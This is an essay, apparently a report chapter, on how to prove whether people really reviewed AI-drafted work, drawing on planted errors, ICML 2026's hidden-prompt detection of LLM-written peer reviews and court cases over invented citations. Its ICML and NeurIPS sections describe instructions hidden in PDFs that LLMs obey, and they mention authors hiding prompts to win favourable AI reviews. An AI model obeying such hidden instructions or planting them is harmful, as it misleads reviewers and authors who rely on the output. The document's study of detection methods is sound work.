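The surveyor's firm could avoid much of the guesswork by putting errors into a draft before she reviews it. If it changes ten details in an AI-drafted report and lists them, it can later count both the errors she corrected and the ones she missed. It can also use errors it has already tried on other surveyors, so it knows how often a careful person catches them. Because the firm made the list before she signed, nobody can say it decided afterwards which errors she should have noticed.

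The firm can also place the errors at random. Suppose four of the ten planted errors land on the first five pages and six land later, and the reviewer corrects only the first four. Assume that genuine reviewers catch 70% of such errors, and that missing one doesn't make missing another more likely. Someone who had read the later pages would then miss all six errors there only about once in 1,400 times, so this reviewer very probably stopped reading partway through.

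Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain, a technique software engineers call error seeding. If a reviewer corrects seven of the ten planted errors and 14 real ones, the draft probably had about 20 real errors, and about six are still in it. The estimate is only good if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

### How many misses it takes

At a detection rate of 70%, a genuine reviewer misses one planted error 30% of the time and three in a row 2.7% of the time. Three misses therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 37 in favor of no review, but that may not be enough to accuse someone. A firm that plants three errors for each of 200 surveyors should expect about five of them to miss all three even if everyone does the required checks. If 20 of the 200 skip their checks, about one in five of those who miss all three will have done their checks.

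Harder errors need longer tests. At the 28.7% rate from the *BMJ* trial, it takes 14 misses in a row to bring the probability for a genuine reviewer below 1%. The misses also tend to cluster in the same people, and the correlation of 0.12 fitted to the *BMJ* data makes the test much longer:

| Detection rate | Misses in a row needed if independent | Misses in a row needed with a correlation of 0.12 |
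|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 13 |
| 28.7% | 14 | 46 |

Spreading the planted errors over several months would help if reviewers miss several at once because they are having a bad day, but not if some people are worse at finding errors. To check for a difference in skill, the firm could compare the surveyor's results with and without a colleague sitting beside her. If she catches eight out of ten planted errors with the colleague there and none out of ten alone, lack of skill is not a good explanation for the misses.

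Catching even one planted error can be strong evidence that the reviewer checked the draft. The firm can run the draft through its spellchecker and any AI tools beforehand to see whether they would have removed the error without her.

Some planted errors are too hard to find to show whether a human reviewed the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. At that rate, it would take 362 such flaws before a genuine reviewer had less than a 1% chance of missing them all.

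### Baggage screeners, data raters and people who approve decisions

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for decades. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to raise an alarm. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial, whether or not they caught it. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure a screener's detection rate from them. Adding artificial threats also means that screeners see threats more often, which may improve detection, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

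Companies that pay raters to label data include some items with known answers, often called gold questions, and drop raters who get too many wrong. This catches raters who click at random, but it is much less useful against a rater who pastes in a capable model's answers, because the model will get most gold questions right. To detect that, the company needs items that the model gets wrong.

The surveyor's firm could also plant errors among the damp photographs, where six shared mistakes were too few to show whether she had reviewed the AI's grades. It could take photographs that experts have already graded, attach a wrong grade as if the AI had given it, and mix them into her batch. If careful reviewers accept half of such grades, the firm would need to plant at least seven for a careful reviewer's chance of accepting them all to fall below 1%.

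Regulators have begun to suggest similar tests for people who approve automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regular "red team" anomaly injections, which are simulated faults that operators should notice. Institutions should run them only when this would not harm operators' performance or affect the public, and should record how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS designed the checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of legal compliance.

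In the UK, the ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI is given deliberately misleading information. This presumably tests whether she sticks to her own judgement, which is a different skill from noticing an error. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight for each high-risk use.

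An operator may notice an anomaly and still approve the output. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. A good test would record what operators approved and also ask them what they noticed.

Researchers have run such tests on people overseeing AI, including the paid testers who each received one dangerous command. Only 13.6% caught it, so a single miss has a likelihood ratio of just 1.2 and is almost no evidence about the person who missed it, though the result for the whole group is much more informative.

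### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The largest recent case involved planted text rather than planted errors. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. It had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative one banned it, and the permissive one allowed it for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper or drafting the review.

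Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on the ban for their own papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to review under the ban. On the review form, ICML also asked each reviewer to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy, and warned that breaking it could get their own papers rejected.

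The organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of each paper, where a person reading the page wouldn't see them but a language model given the file could read them. The instructions were to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models they tested followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

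Both phrases appeared in 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban on language models. The 506 people who wrote them had agreed not to use one. A person checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer hadn't simply noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

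ICML requires some authors to review in return for having their own papers considered, and 398 of the 506 were these reciprocal reviewers. The organisers gave them the heaviest penalty by rejecting the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. Some of the reviewers later wrote in to admit what they had done.

### Controlling false accusations

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. One co-author, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

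A simpler test would look for phrases that language models use often and people use rarely. Rao and colleagues reject this test because the phrases are rare only on average, so a reviewer who likes one of them would be accused every time she wrote a review. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much AI text.

They solve this by choosing the phrase at random, independently of what the reviewer writes. If the organisers draw one phrase from a list of *W*, and a review written without AI contains *v* of the listed phrases, the probability that it contains the chosen phrase is *v*/*W*. This holds whatever the reviewer's style, because the organisers made the random choice themselves and can count *v* in the finished review.

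For a whole conference, the organisers want to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly flagging even one review. It can't be higher than the sum of the probabilities for the separate reviews:

family-wise error rate ≤ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + …) / *W*

One version of the method asks the model to begin its review with a fake citation that combines one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years, giving 109,989 possible citations. To keep the family-wise error rate at 1%, the reviews may contain no more than 1,099 of these citations in total. If they contain more, the method sets aside the reviews or citations responsible for the most matches. This must happen before anyone looks up which citation belonged to which paper, because the 1% error rate would not be guaranteed if that information affected what was set aside.

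The Bonferroni correction, which exam boards use, would be useless here. It would divide the allowance of 1,099 citations equally among the reviews. With 20,000 reviews, each would get about a twentieth of a citation, so the test would never flag anyone.

ICML's use of two phrases per paper makes a coincidental match far less likely. If, for example, every review written without AI contained eight of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both of a paper's assigned phrases were among those eight would be about 1 in 500 million. Across 53,000 reviews, the chance of even one false flag would be about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same figure for the real reviews.

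The method has also done well on real text. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews Generated by Large Language Models*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues report no false positives among 28,028 human-written reviews from 2021 and 10,022 from 2024. In their earlier experiments, hiding the instruction in white text produced the fake citation in 98.6% of AI-written reviews. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after a second model paraphrased them.

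The surveyor's firm can't have this guarantee for its planted errors. A reviewer who never gives the paper to a language model can match the phrases only by chance, and the organisers can calculate that chance exactly. But careful people regularly miss errors, and the firm can't work out how often from random placement. It has to measure that rate on other surveyors.

### What a flagged review proved

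Agarwal and colleagues claim only that each flagged reviewer used a language model "at some point when composing the review". They say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

That restraint is right because the planted phrases, like trap streets, show where the text came from but not how much checking went with it. A reviewer might have read the whole paper, made her own notes, and then given the notes and the PDF to a chatbot to turn into paragraphs. She would have broken the rule she had agreed to, despite having read the paper. Another reviewer might have skimmed the abstract and typed four vague sentences by hand, and the test would not have flagged him.

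These phrases are also poor evidence that the reviewer didn't read the chatbot's text before submitting it. Rao and colleagues wanted phrases that a person wouldn't notice, so even someone who read the text carefully could have left them in.

The error rate of 1 in 10,000 covers only coincidental matches. If a reviewer asked a student to draft the review and the student used a chatbot, the phrases would appear even though the reviewer had never opened a chatbot herself. She would still be responsible for what she submitted, but an investigator would have to ask to find out what she did herself.

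Passing the test is very weak evidence of having followed the rule. Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey in July, after the review process had ended, and left out the people the organisers had caught. Of the 732 remaining respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model anyway. Respondents may not be typical, but the test clearly missed many violations. Among respondents under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used a language model, but the test flagged only 2.9% of the reviews written under that policy. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless cases, where someone uploads the PDF and pastes in the result.

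### Objections to hidden prompts

Another large conference, NeurIPS, used hidden prompts later in 2026 and met more public resistance. The conference lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbids uploading the papers, which are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that two of the planted phrases were "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

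A person could easily write either of those, so they are reliable evidence only if the organisers chose them at random from a long list or required an unlikely combination. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the prompt contained the same phrases each time, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply. The organisers say they can't discuss the details without making the method less effective, so outsiders can't check.

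Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objects that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. He also says the planted prompts led him to reject a paper. He sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible, and he assumed the paper's authors had planted them. He reversed the decision only after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

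His mistake was understandable, because some authors hide prompts in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML 2025 calls this misconduct but accepts hidden prompts that only detect AI reviewing. A reviewer who finds half-hidden text may struggle to tell who put it there. The NeurIPS committee says it has replied to each reviewer who noticed the prompts and told them not to penalise the papers. That doesn't help authors whose reviewer noticed but never wrote in. ICML handled this better by telling reviewers to report suspected prompts and review the rest of the paper as normal.

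Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review and puts too much of the blame on reviewers. Many respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey blamed excessive workloads for their own inappropriate use of AI. Several praised ICML's test but thought it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many respondents would rather hold reviewers responsible for the quality of what they sign.

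Shah defends the prompts as "viable and feasible" and reports overwhelming support from researchers who are tired of pasted AI reviews. He helped invent the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Still, the hundreds of confirmed violations are good evidence that it works, though they don't resolve Auer's complaint about trust.

### The costs of planting errors

A planted error can end up in a report that is put to use. If the surveyor misses a false repair cost and the firm forgets to restore the real one, the landlord may pay the wrong amount. The firm should therefore hold every test report until someone has checked it against the list of planted errors. Using drafts from closed cases would be safer still, though a surveyor who recognises an old address will know that the draft is a test.

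Hidden text is harder to contain. About 1,000 reviews that ICML's test flagged under the conference's permissive policy also contained both planted phrases, although many of the reviewers may have used a language model only in ways the policy allowed. Unless someone removed the phrases, authors received reviews containing words that no reviewer had chosen. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that some of the prompts authors hid in their own manuscripts have even reached published papers.

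Reviewers also learn to spot tests. ICML's method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. If a single surveyor told her colleagues that the firm tends to change postcodes, they could catch every planted error by checking only the postcodes. Varying the errors and limiting how many people know which errors were planted both help.

Choosing errors of the right difficulty is probably the hardest part. Someone skimming would catch a repair cost of £4 million, while a flaw like the one that 78 of 79 reviews missed would make careful people look negligent. The firm can get realistic errors by reusing mistakes that the AI made in earlier drafts. Its reviewers' corrections include only the mistakes that people already catch, so it should also have someone audit a sample of old drafts in full and use the errors that reviewers missed.

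Planted errors can change how people review, even when they are realistic. If planting makes errors more common than usual, reviewers may become more alert, and the measured detection rate will be higher than in ordinary work. Some reviewers may also stop after finding a few errors, as Greenhalgh did with the *BMJ* paper, and miss real ones because they found the planted ones first.

Reviewers can consent to a rule without knowing how the organisers will enforce it. ICML told reviewers in its published policy about the ban, the randomised assignments and the possible penalties, but did not mention hidden instructions. That seems acceptable for a clear rule that reviewers had affirmed in writing. Surprising the surveyor with a test of her attention would be less fair, because she could fail it while doing her best.

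Her firm could tell its staff beforehand that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which ones, and explain what will happen if they miss them. It could then show each surveyor the errors after she signs. Under the EDPS checklist, failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". If most of the firm's surveyors miss the same planted error, the firm should look first at their workload and instructions. If one surveyor misses far more than colleagues with similar reports, the firm has reason to look at her working notes and ask how she checks drafts.

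## Standards of proof in courts and regulation

The standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before making a finding. The strength of evidence needed against the surveyor depends on who is judging her and what they can do to her. Her firm might ask her to check the references again, the landlord might sue for his money back, and a professional body might end her career.

A prima facie case, such as the one against Musser based on the fourteen traps, is enough evidence to require an answer, but it isn't yet a finding against anyone.

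Courts decide most civil claims, including the landlord's, on the balance of probabilities, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. American courts also have a higher civil standard, clear and convincing evidence, which many states require before they discipline a lawyer. The criminal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges tell juries that they must be sure of the defendant's guilt.

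The table gives the likelihood ratio that would be needed to meet each standard of proof if we expressed that standard as a percentage. The percentages and base rates are the author's illustrations.

| Standard | Illustrative probability | Ratio needed at a 10% base rate | Ratio needed at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | more than 50% | above 9 | above 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 27 | 3 |
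| Criminal standard | 95% | 171 | 19 |

Courts do not adopt such percentages. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal disapproved of asking jurors to use a formula like the one behind this table to combine evidence. The figures still show how far apart the standards are. At a 10% base rate, the nine surviving errors, with a combined ratio of 7, would meet none of the standards. A made-up citation with a ratio of 50 would meet the first two, but only as proof that the surveyor didn't open the references. To reach 171, the landlord would need another, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of about 3.4.

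The surveyor's employer may need less proof. When an English firm dismisses someone for misconduct, an employment tribunal mainly asks whether the firm honestly believed the accusation, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The surveyor could lose her job without anyone proving that she skipped a check, so the quality of the firm's investigation matters a lot.

### Five cases that did not exist

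Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, took Haringey council in London to court for failing to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, signed a document citing five earlier cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) describes how two courts assessed this.

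The first judge, Ritchie, heard the matter in April 2025. By his account, the barrister told him that she kept photocopied cases in a box, along with a list of what each had decided, and had dragged one of the five cases from the list into her document. He replied that nobody can photocopy a case that doesn't exist. He found that she had included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", but said he couldn't determine whether she had used AI.

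AI authorship was the easiest of the four claims to establish in the damp case, but here it was harder to establish than the failure to check, because the barrister denied using AI and nobody had the draft. Five invented cases are very strong evidence that she hadn't looked them up. They are weaker evidence that she didn't care, since someone who wrongly trusted her own list would have left in the same five. Ritchie had two further pieces of evidence that she didn't care: an explanation he didn't believe, and a letter she had drafted that dismissed the fake citations as "cosmetic errors". He ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

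The case then went to the Divisional Court, where two judges considered whether she might be in contempt of court. She said her list came from various websites, but nobody could find the five cases on any of them. She no longer had the list, because a senior colleague had advised her to delete it. The court saw two possible explanations: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt, so the court held that the threshold for starting proceedings was met.

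The barrister raised a third possibility, that she might have read AI-written summaries at the top of search results without realising what they were. In that case, her denial could have been honest. Sharp notes that the barrister's lawyers offered no evidence that the fake cases came from such summaries and didn't directly argue that they had. That was a fair reason to set the possibility aside at this stage, when the judges were asking only whether she *may* have committed contempt. To convict her, a court would have had to be sure that this explanation was false.

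The judges decided not to proceed, partly because they couldn't easily settle some factual disputes in such proceedings. They also wanted to know whether the people training her had failed her, which they couldn't establish in a case against her alone. She was very junior, and a judge had already criticised her in public and referred her to her regulator. The judges referred her again and warned other lawyers not to treat their leniency as a precedent.

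Contempt requires that the person knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true. Negligence isn't enough, so proof that nobody checked a citation doesn't prove contempt. In a second case that the court heard alongside Ayinde's, a solicitor had filed material citing 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. He admitted relying on research by his client, who had used AI. One of the fakes was a supposed decision by Mrs Justice Dias, and the solicitor's side had cited it to Dias herself. That error was strong evidence that he hadn't checked, but also good evidence that he wasn't lying. The court reasoned that a deliberate deception of this kind could never have worked, and accepted that he hadn't known the material was false.

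### The typing-error defence

The Californian lawyers in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation for their errors. Mike Singh Sethi had signed an immigration brief with two non-existent cases and two quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. The government's lawyers, who had good reason to look for mistakes, didn't mention any of this in their reply. Before the hearing, Sethi asked to correct two "typographical errors". The numbers in each citation give the volume and page of the law reports:

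| Citation in the brief | Case he said he meant |
|---|---|
| Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | Udo v. Garland, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | Lai v. Holder, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

To make these mistakes by accident, a typist would have had to get the name, volume and page wrong in both citations, and the year wrong in one. The replacement cases didn't support the points in the brief either. The judges concluded that the errors were "not plausibly typographical". They accepted that typing errors happen, and that a quotation can end up attached to the wrong case when someone rearranges a paragraph, but Sethi hadn't claimed that this had happened to his.

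The invented Eduardo case also appeared, with the same volume and page, in a brief that Sethi had filed for another client. The likely explanations are that someone copied one brief from the other or that both used a common source, perhaps the same AI model. Copying would make the lawyers' claim of copy-and-paste errors a little more believable, but it would also mean that whoever copied the citation hadn't looked it up.

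The court inferred from the errors that Sethi had not read the cases. It adopted a California court's reasoning that a lawyer who had read them would have noticed that they lacked the quotations, didn't support the argument, or didn't exist. This is the landlord's argument, and it is much stronger here than for a misdated visit, because it is hard to miss that a case doesn't exist when trying to read it.

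The judges had evidence beyond the errors themselves. At the hearing, Sethi's colleague, William Rounds, revealed that an unlicensed employee had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it. The two men later wrote that they "do not normally vet citations". Sethi had reviewed the brief in some sense and may have read the argument closely, but the court found that he hadn't reviewed the authorities.

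The Ninth Circuit also said that a lawyer must read a case and judge whether it supports the point, not just confirm that it exists and is roughly on the right subject. Sethi cited one real case on whether a witness was believable, but that case was about a late request to reopen proceedings. A search for its name would have shown that the case existed, but not that it was about a different issue.

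Most of the punishment was for what the lawyers said afterwards. Sethi and Rounds received financial penalties and six-month suspensions from practising before the court, and the judges said they might have imposed less if the two had admitted the problem at once. The judges inferred that both men knew the errors weren't typing mistakes. I am less sure of that than of the finding that nobody read the cases, since a busy lawyer may accept an innocent explanation too readily. But Rounds also told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded within minutes that someone might have, so he couldn't have known that his first answer was true.

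### When AI does the checking

Steven Feldman, a lawyer defending a trademark claim in New York, counted 14 faulty citations among the 60 in his brief. According to Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, he testified that he had run some of his arguments through one AI research tool, used a second to check the brief's citations, and then run the brief through AI once more. He suggested that this process had introduced the errors. When the judge asked, he agreed that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself.

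Failla didn't believe that the checking had caused the errors, and concluded that AI had invented the citations and Feldman had failed to verify them. On either explanation, he had not done the check his role required, because lawyers in that court must read the authorities they rely on and three rounds of software are not a substitute. In this report's terms, his review of the citations was nominal, even though the brief had been through more checks than many briefs get.

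He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in response to the judge's demand for an explanation. In the last, he cited a non-existent version of a case called Himmelstein and included a screenshot of search results to show that it was real. The results listed the correct Himmelstein case first and a different case with a similar name third, but neither matched his citation. Judge Failla entered judgment against his client without ruling on the merits of its defence.

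### Punishing a breach without proving that nobody looked

These American judges could punish the lawyers without determining exactly how much they had reviewed. A lawyer's signature on a brief certifies that he has reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy. In the Ninth Circuit's view, he breaks the rules when he signs and files a false citation, whether AI or the lawyer himself made it up. The court therefore needs only the brief, the signature and proof that the citation is false.

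A duty like this doesn't make every mistake punishable. A judge in Failla's court who raises the matter herself must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith before imposing sanctions. She can consider warnings he ignored, and Feldman had ignored several. A lawyer who looked up every case and misread one should be safe from sanctions.

The landlord could use a similar argument. If the surveyor's contract promised that every reference was genuine, he only has to show that one isn't. If it promised reasonable care and skill, as English law normally assumes, he has to show that a competent surveyor would have caught the error, but not that she never read the report. This makes it easier for him to recover some money, but people may later repeat the result as "she signed it without reading it", which he never had to prove. A finding about her should state which duty she broke.

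### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

Human review is itself a legal question when people use AI to make decisions about others. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

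To find grants to cancel, a DOGE employee named Justin Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects that the agency's own staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" and requested an answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a whaling museum's new pavilion, the last apparently because the application described the experience as "inclusive".

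The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons.

That finding rests mostly on testimony and the lack of any counterexample, though the absurd answers make it easier to believe. Cavanaugh testified that they had read only the short descriptions, not the applications. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to one case where he had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared the grant. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI. If Fox had rejected even one answer in a hundred on a list that size, there should have been about ten examples to offer.

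On their own, the answers would have been weaker evidence, because the question was so broad that a reviewer who shared the outlook behind it might have read some of them and agreed. Fox did agree with one, testifying that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI". We need to know what standard a reviewer was applying before we can treat an answer as an error the reviewer should have caught. McMahon didn't have to decide this, because the government can't cancel grants for expressing ideas it dislikes, whether or not it identifies those ideas correctly.

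She also decided the case without a trial, which a judge can do when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The government knew better than anyone what its staff had done, yet it could offer no evidence of a review. The landlord's case is different because he has to prove his own accusation.

The letters cancelling the grants carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but DOGE staff had typed it. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf". The day before most of the letters went out, McDonald had written to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI. He had therefore probably read some of ChatGPT's reasons, though nobody had told him where they came from. He had no power to act on them, so anyone who relied on the signature to decide whom to investigate would have chosen the wrong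 person.

### Human involvement in automated decisions

European law has dealt with token reviewers for longer. Suppose the landlord uses AI to score people who apply to rent his flats, and an assistant approves every rejection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and specific laws. EU regulators say in their guidance that an organisation can't avoid the rule through token human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

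In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Having a person at the bank issue the refusal therefore does not always avoid the rule.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The new law allows more of these decisions than EU law does, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a human intervene. The recruitment manager in the ICO's example, who only glances at candidates marked red, would probably be making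 solely automated decisions about them.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until then, someone who wants to challenge a token review in the EU will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

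The burden of proof often falls on the organisation. The GDPR requires it to be able to show that it complies, and in a 2023 case about a hacked tax agency the Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove that its security was adequate. The same reasoning should apply to human involvement, because a rejected tenant cannot see what the landlord's assistant did. In a Dutch case from the same year, Uber said that its staff had reviewed decisions to bar drivers for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge they had.

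This rule is sensible for organisations, which can choose what records to keep, but it shouldn't apply to the people who work for them. If the landlord can't prove that his assistant reviewed an application properly, the applicant should win. But his lack of proof doesn't show that the assistant skipped the review, and he would need other evidence before disciplining her.

### Records of what the reviewer did

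When the grants case began, the government produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. At that stage McMahon wasn't persuaded that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers. After she ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the lawyers questioned the people involved. The plaintiffs then won on that point. The errors had been in the spreadsheets from the start, but the plaintiffs needed other records to show who had made the decisions and how.

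Direct records can be far more informative than errors because they concern the check itself. Suppose the surveyor's firm logs its staff's web browsing, and the log doesn't show her looking up the made-up reference. If the log captures 95% of the searches that careful surveyors make, the missing entry has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying this by the reference's own ratio of 50 gives 1,000 if the two are independent. At a 10% base rate, that means a 99% probability that she skipped the check. But if 30% of careful surveyors look things up on their phones, the missing entry has a ratio of only 3.3. The combined ratio is then 167, just short of the 171 in the table. Before relying on a log, the firm should find out how often it fails to record checks that people did make.

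A record of how long a document was open is most useful as evidence when the time is too short for anyone to have read it. A twelve-page report in ordinary prose takes about 15 minutes to read. If the surveyor's account had the report open for 50 seconds before she approved it, she didn't read it on that screen, although she may have read a printed copy. An hour would be much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she could have left the file open while doing something else.

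An edit history helps show who did what. In the Ayinde case, a paralegal at the law centre had sent the letter about "cosmetic errors", and the documents suggested she had written it. Internal emails and notes later showed that the barrister had drafted it and that the paralegal's supervisor had told her to send it. The first judge couldn't have known this because those records were still confidential. The second court cleared her completely.

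Rates of disagreement with the AI, like a long run of approvals, mean little unless we know how often the AI was wrong. *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a commentary on the grants ruling by the law firm Sidley, treats the absence of any disagreement as a red flag. That is fair for a list with so many strange answers. The commentary also advises companies to document their reviews and to expect courts to examine their prompts and outputs. A company that follows this advice can defend its careful reviewers as well as catch the careless ones.

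Testimony is the hardest evidence to weigh. An admission such as the one by Sethi and Rounds is strong evidence because it harmed them, though people sometimes admit too much, hoping for a lighter penalty. A denial may be sincere but wrong, so it is more useful to ask the surveyor for details that someone else can check, such as which references she opened and what she found in them.

### Safeguards for the reviewer

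Before looking for more evidence, the landlord or the firm should write down exactly what they think the surveyor failed to do. A search history, for example, can confirm or refute the claim "She did not look up the references." If the accusation changes whenever she answers it, her accusers will always find something that fits, and she can't defend herself.

They need both the AI's original draft and the version she signed to trace each error and count her corrections. If the firm threw the draft away, it should not hold the missing draft against her.

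None of these courts measured how often a careful lawyer misses an invented case. The judges assumed that anyone who looked would notice one, which is a safe assumption for invented cases but not for a wrong date or a flawed diagnosis. For errors like those, the firm should first test whether other surveyors notice them in the same draft.

The surveyor should have a chance to explain before anyone decides. Before American judges punish a lawyer, they must tell him what he is accused of and under what authority, and give him a chance to respond. English rules give lawyers similar protection before a court makes them pay the other side's wasted costs. The surveyor needs the list of errors, access to her own files and time to search them. It would be better to let her answer in writing. Ayinde's barrister said that she had been extremely upset at the first hearing and had explained herself badly,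 and she later denied having mentioned a box of photocopies. The firm also should not expect the surveyor to remember every link she opened six months ago.

Someone other than the accuser should hear the surveyor's answer. Failla cites, as a reason for restraint, an earlier warning that a judge who raises misconduct herself may become "accuser, fact finder and sentencing judge". A manager who finds the errors, investigates them and decides whether to dismiss the surveyor is in the same position, usually with less training.

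The amount of corroboration should depend on the penalty. The made-up citation justifies rechecking every reference in the report, and perhaps refunding part of the fee. Before the firm disciplines the surveyor for skipping the check, it should have other evidence, such as a browsing log it has tested or the same failure in several other reports. To report her to her professional body for dishonesty, the firm also needs evidence that she knew she hadn't done the checks when she signed, and errors in the report are poor evidence of that.
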